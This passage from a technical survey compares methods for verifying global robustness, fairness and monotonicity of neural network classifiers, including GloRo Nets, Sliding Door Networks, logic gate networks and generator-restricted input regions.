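Adding more classes poses no difficulty in principle. With n classes, the network chooses class i when its score is higher than each of the others, which gives n − 1 inequalities on the scores. Substituting the weighted sums layer by layer turns these into inequalities on the inputs, but the number of activation patterns makes this difficult in practice.

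Sun and colleagues reduce that number with a new activation function. Their Sliding Door Network divides each layer's neurons into groups of equal size. The first group whose sums are all positive is the "active door", and the layer multiplies its values by a constant (2 in the main experiments). The first group whose sums are all negative is the "inactive door", and the layer sets its values to zero. All other values pass through unchanged.

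A layer's pattern now depends only on which groups are the doors. With m groups, there are m(m − 1) patterns with both doors, 2m with just one and one with neither, for a total of m² + m + 1. The smallest network in the study has 16 groups of four neurons in its first layer and 12 groups of two in its second. This gives 273 × 157, or about 43,000, patterns, whereas its 88 ReLUs could otherwise have up to 3 × 10²⁶.

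The number of patterns still multiplies from layer to layer, so five layers of 20 groups would have about 10¹³. There are even more regions than patterns, because a door must be the *first* group of its kind. Every earlier group must therefore fail to qualify, and a group of four can fail to be all positive in several ways.

The new function's output can jump when its input barely changes, a drawback that Sun and colleagues don't discuss as a robustness problem. Suppose a group has the values 3 and −0.01, so the group is not a door and the values pass through unchanged. If a tiny change to the network's input turns −0.01 into 0.01, the group may become the active door, and the 3 jumps to 6. Unlike the scores of a ReLU network, a Sliding Door Network's scores can therefore make large jumps between almost identical inputs, and there may be no limit on how steeply they change.

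Sun and colleagues define a network as globally robust if its input space contains no adversarial examples. They look for these examples in two kinds of suspicious region: small islands of a class that are disconnected from the rest of it, and protruding regions, where the same class fills only a small share of the surrounding space. The user sets the limits for "small". Unlike confidence-based robustness, this definition has no ε or confidence threshold. The search would flag a rare class that correctly occupies a small region, and would miss a large region where the network is consistently wrong.

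The method computes the regions with exact algebra, but its later steps rely on random sampling. It samples points near each boundary to find which regions touch, and points inside a surrounding box to estimate the regions' sizes. A finding of "no suspicious regions" is therefore an estimate, not a sound proof.

The complete check ran only on an artificial problem with two inputs and two classes, where it correctly found the suspicious regions. Sun and colleagues also found adversarial examples for a ten-class network trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 4×4 pixels. On full-size MNIST digits, they measured only accuracy. Four Sliding Door Networks scored between 95.1% and 95.5%, compared with 97.8% to 98.3% for ordinary networks with the same numbers of neurons. The error rate more than doubled, although they call the drop in accuracy slight.

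### Abstaining near a boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the network decline to answer. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have an extra output for "abstain", and the property is

for all x, x′:  ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε  ⇒  F(x) = F(x′), or F abstains on at least one of them

Here F is the network's answer. TwoSafe's symmetric property has the same form, but uses low confidence instead of abstention. TwoSafe has to search for violations after training, whereas a GloRo Net abstains often enough to make violations impossible.

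The rule for abstaining uses a Lipschitz constant for each class, which is a number Kᵢ such that the score sᵢ never changes by more than Kᵢ times the distance between two inputs. If the network predicts class i at x, the score for "abstain" is

the highest value of sⱼ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r over all other classes j

where r is a chosen radius. The proof that this works takes two steps:

1. If sᵢ(x) is above the score for "abstain", class i leads every other class j by more than Kᵢr + Kⱼr. Within distance r of x, the two scores can't move by more than that in total, so class i still wins.
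2. Set r = ε/2, and take two inputs within ε of each other that both get an answer. As in TwoSafe's midpoint argument, both must have the same class as the point halfway between them, so the two answers are equal.

Neither step depends on the number of classes. Another class can overtake class i only by closing its own gap to class i, so the rule compares class i with each other class separately and takes the worst case. This requires n − 1 additions and a maximum for each input. The rule doesn't need to search over ordered pairs of classes, because class i is already fixed as the network's prediction at x.

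This is the earlier rule for output bounds with Kᵢr in place of δᵢ, and it can be far too cautious for the same reason. Leino and colleagues therefore give a tighter version that bounds the change in sᵢ − sⱼ for each pair of classes. With 200 classes there are 19,900 pairs, but the constants don't depend on the input, so a user needs to compute them only once.

A simple upper bound on Kᵢ is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the distance between two points. In the tiny network, each of the two layers of weights can stretch a distance by up to √2 and the ReLUs never stretch it, so y changes by at most twice the distance between two inputs. For ε = 0.1, the network should abstain when y is between 0.9 and 1.1. Any input that gets "high" and any input that gets "low" then have values of y more than 0.2 apart, so the inputs are more than 0.1 apart. The input (0.9,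 0.2) still gets "high", but (0.52, 0.2), where y is 1.04, gets no answer.

This bound is useless for large networks trained in the ordinary way. Leino and colleagues measured bounds several orders of magnitude higher on ordinary networks than on GloRo Nets, and the ordinary networks had a certified accuracy of 0.0% in all their tests. GloRo training solves this by treating "abstain" as a class that is never correct. The network is penalized each time it abstains on a training example, which pushes the weights towards less steep scores.

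### What abstaining costs

A network that always abstains satisfies the property vacuously, so the important figure is how often a GloRo Net answers correctly. The table gives the results from 2021. The radius r is a Euclidean distance over the whole image, and the last column counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly without abstaining.

| Dataset | Classes | Radius r | Ordinary network, correct | GloRo Net with abstaining switched off, correct | GloRo Net, correct and certified |
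|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 10 | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.14 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.14 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

The Tiny-ImageNet network has 200 classes, while the networks in TwoSafe's experiments have at most six and those in VHAGaR's have at most ten. The guarantee also covers every input, not just those inside a box.

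The distances are small, though. On CIFAR-10, two images that get different answers must be more than 0.28 apart, twice the radius. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, moves each one by only about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps. Leino and colleagues found that their bound on Kᵢ is loose when the tolerance applies to each pixel separately, as it does in TwoSafe and SABRE.

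Some of the abstentions are unnecessary. Attacks within the radius failed on 69.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so up to 10.8% of the images may be safe but uncertified. The computed Lipschitz bound for that network was 15.8, but a search found no change steeper than 11.0. If the true Lipschitz constant were 11.0, using it would raise the certified share from 58% to 64%.

Certification itself takes almost no time because the constants are fixed after training. A GloRo Net certified its answers on the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and returns the most common result, certified 64.2% of the images but took more than ten hours, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

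Most of the time a GloRo Net requires is spent on training. Leino and colleagues describe its training time as comparable to an ordinary network's, which is fair for one pass through the data, but a GloRo Net needs many more passes. Multiplying their time per pass by the number of passes gives about 92 minutes for CIFAR-10, compared with three and a half minutes for the ordinary network. For Tiny-ImageNet, it gives about nine hours, compared with ten minutes.

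### Replacing the arithmetic with logic

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* uses networks that have no weights or continuous scores. Each unit is a logic gate that reads two bits and outputs one. The connections between gates are random, and training chooses which of the 16 possible two-bit operations each gate performs. To convert a numerical input such as age to bits, the method divides its range into up to 20 intervals and switches on more bits for higher values.

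Each class has its own block of output bits, and its score is the number of bits in that block that are on. The network's confidence is the winning class's score divided by the sum of all the scores. If five classes score 40, 10, 5, 5 and 0, the confidence is 40/60, or 0.67. Softmax would give the winning class a confidence of almost 1 for the same scores, so confidence thresholds for these networks aren't comparable with thresholds for softmax networks.

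This definition avoids most of the problems that softmax causes with more than two classes. Counting bits is exact, so the method has no approximation error that grows with the number of classes and doesn't need a threshold of at least one half. One logical formula encodes two copies of the network, the closeness condition and the confidence condition. A SAT solver, which decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula, then looks for a violation. Requiring the two answers to differ takes only one clause per class ("if class c wins on x, it doesn't win on x′"), so a single query covers every pair of classes.

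The researchers tested global fairness and robustness on networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. To see the effect of more classes, they built a five-class version of the Adult task from a newer census:

| | Adult | Adult-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46,033 | 195,665 |
| Attributes | 7 | 7 |
| Classes | 2 | 5 income brackets |
| Output bits per class in the largest network | 150 | 60 |
| Robustness with a tolerance of 4 or 5 intervals | no input reaches the proven threshold | inputs reach it in at least some networks |

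For fairness, the search for the smallest safe threshold finished within its eight-hour limit on every Adult and Adult-5 network. Verification was generally faster with more classes. The researchers suggest this is because the confidence takes fewer distinct values. A separate test on Adult supports this explanation, since enlarging the output layer increased the solving time substantially, while adding gates to the earlier layers increased it only a little.

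The five-class networks, however, divide the same number of output gates among more classes, so each class has fewer bits. Keeping 150 bits per class would take 750 output gates for five classes and 15,000 for a hundred, and the experiments don't test how the solver performs with that many.

The number of input bits may matter more than the number of classes. German Credit has two classes but 16 attributes, and verification timed out on most of its networks with more than 100 gates per layer. By contrast, each fixed-threshold fairness query on a three-class COMPAS network with 300 gates per layer took less than ten seconds.

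The researchers also checked whether any input reaches each proven threshold, which the 2024 work on duplicated networks did not do. For fairness, some input always reached the threshold. For robustness on Adult, no input reached it in any network when each numerical attribute could move by four or five intervals, which is up to a quarter of its range, so those guarantees are vacuous. The search stops within 0.05 of a threshold at which a violation exists, so in these cases some input within 0.05 of the network's highest confidence can still change class.

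These networks have good accuracy on small tabular datasets. The larger ones reach about 83% on Adult, close to the ordinary networks in the fairness studies. Image classification is harder, and the researchers leave verifying complex image tasks to future work.

### What an existing network can still use

Sliding Door Networks, GloRo Nets and logic gate networks all have to be trained from scratch, and their guarantees don't carry over to an older network trained on the same data. An organisation that has already tested and approved a classifier would have to train, test and approve a new one. The exception is the softmax version of the equation method, which works on an existing network because rewriting ReLU as mReLU doesn't change the network's outputs.

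An existing network can also get the abstaining guarantee without retraining. Leino and colleagues point out that a GloRo Net behaves like an ordinary classifier combined with a local verifier that withholds every answer it can't certify within ε/2. The midpoint argument applies to any network combined with such a verifier, regardless of the number of classes. However, the verifier has to run on each new input, which can take far too long, as the 2026 competition's CIFAR-10 results show.

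On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues' ordinary network stayed correct under attack on only 31.9% of the test images. Even a perfect local verifier could certify correct answers on no more than that, compared with 58.4% at the same radius for the GloRo Net, which was trained to be certified.

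## Other global properties, and which inputs they should cover

Users may want guarantees other than robustness and fairness across a whole region of inputs. For example, a bank may need to know that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. The construction by Boetius and Leue from the first section is a general way to check such properties. For each new property, the user only has to change the front network, which produces the inputs to compare, and the back network, which tests the results.

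### A higher income never lowers the score

Suppose the tiny network is a credit-scoring model, where x₁ is income, x₂ is savings and y is the score. The claim is

for all x, x′:  x₁ ≤ x′₁ and x₂ = x′₂  ⇒  y(x) ≤ y(x′)

The combined network works as follows:

1. Its free inputs are two incomes, a and b, and one savings value, each between 0 and 1.
2. The front network sorts the incomes. The lower one is a − max(0, a − b) and the higher one is b + max(0, a − b), so a single ReLU is enough.
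3. One copy of the tiny network scores the lower income and the other scores the higher income, both with the same savings.
4. The back network subtracts the first score from the second.

The result is never negative, because y is either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂ and both rise with income.

As printed, Boetius and Leue's monotonicity formula omits the condition that the other inputs are equal. Without that condition, the formula requires an applicant with income 0.6 and no savings, who scores 1.2, to score at least as high as one with income 0.5 and savings of 1, who scores 1.5. It also requires applicants with equal incomes to have equal scores, so the score could depend only on income. Sharing the other inputs between the two copies, as above, fixes this and leaves fewer free inputs.

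To prove monotonicity, a verifier needs an exact lower bound on any part of the box that contains equal incomes. The output is exactly zero when a and b are equal, so even a bound of −0.0001 is too low. Splitting the input ranges tightens the bounds but may never make them exact, while splitting on ReLUs eventually does. A user who can tolerate a small drop in the score, such as 0.001, can add that amount to the output to make the proof easier.

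### The same recipe for other properties

| Property | Inputs compared | The back network's output is zero or more when |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | two that differ in one attribute | the chosen score doesn't fall |
| Bounded change | two within ε | no score moves by more than δ |
| Robustness with abstention | two within ε | the network abstains on one of them or gives both the same class |
| Lipschitz continuity | any two | no score moves by more than K times the distance between the inputs |
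| Dependency fairness | one for each value of a protected attribute | some class wins in every copy |

Proving that a network is Lipschitz continuous with constant K gives a bound δ = Kε for every distance ε. This bound can be much too high. If a score rises by 0.1 over a distance of 0.01 and is flat elsewhere, K must be at least 10. The bound at ε = 0.1 is then at least 1, although the score can't change by more than 0.1.

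Dependency fairness is the same requirement as individual fairness, but the recipe compares all the protected groups in one query. For five groups and a network with 20 ReLUs, the combined network has 100 ReLUs before adding the class comparison. Checking each pair of groups separately takes ten queries with 40 ReLUs each. The separate queries should be easier, judging by the number of possible on/off patterns.

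To test whether two copies agree, the back network can subtract the highest score in each copy from every class's score, take the lower of the two results for each class, and then take the highest of those. This covers all the classes in one query and adds 4n − 3 ReLUs, which is 37 for ten classes and 3,997 for a thousand. The result is zero if the copies agree and negative if they don't. It is never positive because the formula also compares each class with itself, so the bound has to be exact even where one class wins easily. Comparing each class only with the others would allow a looser bound there.

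### Monotonicity with several classes

The number of classes matters more for monotonicity, which requires outputs that can be ordered, as the values of a single credit score can. If a network has separate scores for approving, referring and refusing an application, proving that a higher income never lowers the approval score isn't enough. A higher income might raise the approval score from 2 to 2.5 and the refusal score from 1 to 3, which changes the answer from approval to refusal.

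If the user ranks approval above referral and referral above refusal, the claim becomes that a higher income never leads to a worse outcome. The verifier has to rule out three changes: approval to referral, approval to refusal, and referral to refusal. For n ranked classes, there are n(n − 1)/2 such changes, or 45 for ten classes.

A shortcut is to prove that the approval score minus the referral score, and the referral score minus the refusal score, never fall as income rises. With n classes, this takes only n − 1 proofs, because adding neighbouring differences gives the difference between any two scores. The condition is stricter than necessary, so a network can fail it even if its answers never get worse as income rises.

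Some classes, such as left and right turns in a collision-avoidance network, have no natural ranking. A user can still make a claim about one class at a time, such as that more smoke never changes an alarm system's output from "fire" to something else. Each such claim involves comparing one class with all the other classes.

### Which verifiers can take these queries

Boetius and Leue report no experiments and leave testing to future work. They name α,β-CROWN as the most promising verifier because it already accepted networks with arbitrary connections. The closest test is by Kim and colleagues, who used α,β-CROWN to refute fairness.

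The tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected in 2026 show gaps in what some verifiers support. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and nnenum only partly supports connections that skip layers. Agate could not read strict inequalities, which are needed to check monotonicity. Monotonicity is violated only when the score strictly falls, so a query that also accepted equal scores would count two identical applicants as a counterexample.

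If a tool doesn't support branching, a user can sometimes stack the copies into one ordinary network, with zero weights between them. The designers of one of the competition's test sets did this for networks with several parallel paths.

VNN-LIB 2.0, the query language that Daggitt and three co-authors defined, makes the merged network unnecessary. A query can declare a second copy as equal to the first, so the verifier can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. Merging the copies beforehand hides their equality from the verifier and produces a different file from the one the user will deploy. The language offers addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". It has no exponential function, so a user must write a softmax threshold as a margin unless the network itself ends in softmax.

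The 2026 competition's "monotonic" test set doesn't show whether any tool can prove monotonicity, because all 50 of its properties were false.

### Replacing the box with a generator

All these properties cover every input in a box. For photographs or handwritten digits, almost every point in the box is meaningless noise. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, propose instead covering the outputs of a generative model, a network G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image.

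They use one generator Gc for each class c. A classifier f is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class c,

P( for all z′ with ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε:  class(f(Gc(z′))) = c )  ≥  1 − δ

Here ε limits the change in the random numbers, and δ is the share of generated images that may fail. For each z, the verifier proves an ordinary local property of the combined generator and classifier. The correct class is known in advance, so the verifier doesn't need a second run to compare against or a confidence threshold. Ambiguous images near a decision boundary can count toward δ. The number of generators grows with the number of classes.

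The definition assumes that the generators produce a wide variety of images, that nearly all of these are realistic, and that a small change in z produces a small change in the image. To test the second assumption, Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who identified 96 of them correctly. All five rated 63 of the images near-perfect.

They then measured how often classifiers assigned generated digits to the intended class. One set of generators was trained on the standard MNIST images, and the other on a larger set that included rotated, sheared and shifted copies.

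| Classifier | Standard generators | Generators with altered digits | MNIST test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 98.89% | 92.82% | 99.79% |
| Large, standard training | 99.38% | 93.80% | 99.80% |
| Small, trained on altered digits | 97.84% | 95.2% | 99.90% |
| Large, trained on altered digits | 99.25% | 97.66% | 99.84% |
| Mądry and colleagues' robust network | 98.87% | 93.17% | 99.6% |
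| Defensive distillation | 99.64% | 94.78% | 99.17% |

The second set of generators separates classifiers that look almost identical on the test images. Fijalkow and Gupta also conclude that the two robust networks handle altered digits well, but the table gives little support for this. Mądry and colleagues' network scored between the small and large networks with standard training, and the distilled network was only one point better than the large one.

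These percentages come from sampling, and Fijalkow and Gupta did not verify robustness for any classifier. They estimated that one local check would take dozens of seconds to a few minutes, and that tens of thousands of checks would be needed for a good estimate. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 checks take about three and a half days, and the definition requires them for each of the ten digits. They searched for violations instead, and within a minute their attacks found nearby values of z whose images got different classes.

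Existing tools can now handle single checks of this kind. The 2026 competition included 72 properties of an MNIST classifier joined to a generator that shears a given digit. Six tools solved all 72, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8. Each property covers only variations of one image, so a claim about all digits would need many such proofs.

### Choosing how typical the inputs must be

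An ordinary generator doesn't give the verifier a way to separate common outputs from rare ones. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow model, a generator that also runs in reverse and assigns a probability density to every image. VeriFlow's model stretches or shrinks volume by the same factor everywhere, so the images rank from typical to rare in the same order as the random numbers that generate them.

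This gives the verifier a simple region to search. Suppose z₁ and z₂ each have a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on either side of zero. Their joint density depends only on |z₁| + |z₂|, which is below 3.89 with 90% probability, so the most typical 90% of outputs are those with |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 3.89. This condition can be written as linear inequalities. The flow model is also piecewise linear, so Marabou can handle it together with a ReLU classifier.

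Abu Zaid and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits shrunk to 10×10 pixels. They checked whether the classifier is always confident when it labels an image as a 7, and did the same for 8. Marabou's counterexamples looked like noise when the search covered every possible image, but like a 7 and an 8 when it covered only the most typical 1% of generated digits. A designer can learn much more about the classifier's weaknesses from the recognizable digits.

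Their confidence measure is the class's score minus a tenth of the sum of the other nine scores. It is linear, which makes it convenient for the verifier, but it is neither a margin nor a probability. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted class and all the margins unchanged but raises this confidence by 1.

The proofs are much more limited than the counterexamples, showing only that a classifier outputs 0 on part of the most typical 1% of generated zeros. Marabou and ERAN, a verifier based on over-approximation, both finished within seconds for classifiers with up to 15 layers. On a larger region, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a case that ERAN proved in 20 milliseconds.

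*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies the idea to an aircraft that steers by camera. A generator turns the aircraft's position and a few extra numbers into an image for the controller. The resulting proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting positions, provided the camera captures only images the generator can produce.

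### What the generator leaves out

The main objection to all these methods concerns that condition. If a generator never draws a 7 with a crossbar, the proof doesn't cover such sevens. The classifier may also be weak on them if both networks learned from the same data. Fijalkow and Gupta argue that the choice of generator matters little. They trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection and got nearly the same results from both. But the halves came from the same source, and in their table, adding altered digits to the generators' training data lowered the scores by 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

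The argument for generators is that a proof over the whole box can fail because of inputs that will never occur. The noise images from Marabou are an example. A designer who tries to remove every such failure may waste effort or lose accuracy on real images. The argument is weaker when an attacker can choose the input, because an attacker may well send noise.

It makes sense to try the box first, because a proof over the box covers every realistic input in it without any assumption about a generator. If the only counterexamples are noise, the user can then restrict the region. For tables of personal data, a few inequalities may be enough, such as requiring that years worked not exceed age. The user can also let the network abstain on noise, which the abstention property in the table above allows.

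In principle, a generator can also serve as the front network in Boetius and Leue's construction, which would restrict a two-run property to realistic inputs. The difficulty is that Fijalkow and Gupta's generators and their largest classifier are each larger than any network in the TwoSafe experiments. The generators have 1,792 neurons before the layer that outputs the pixels, and the classifier has 704 in its hidden layers.
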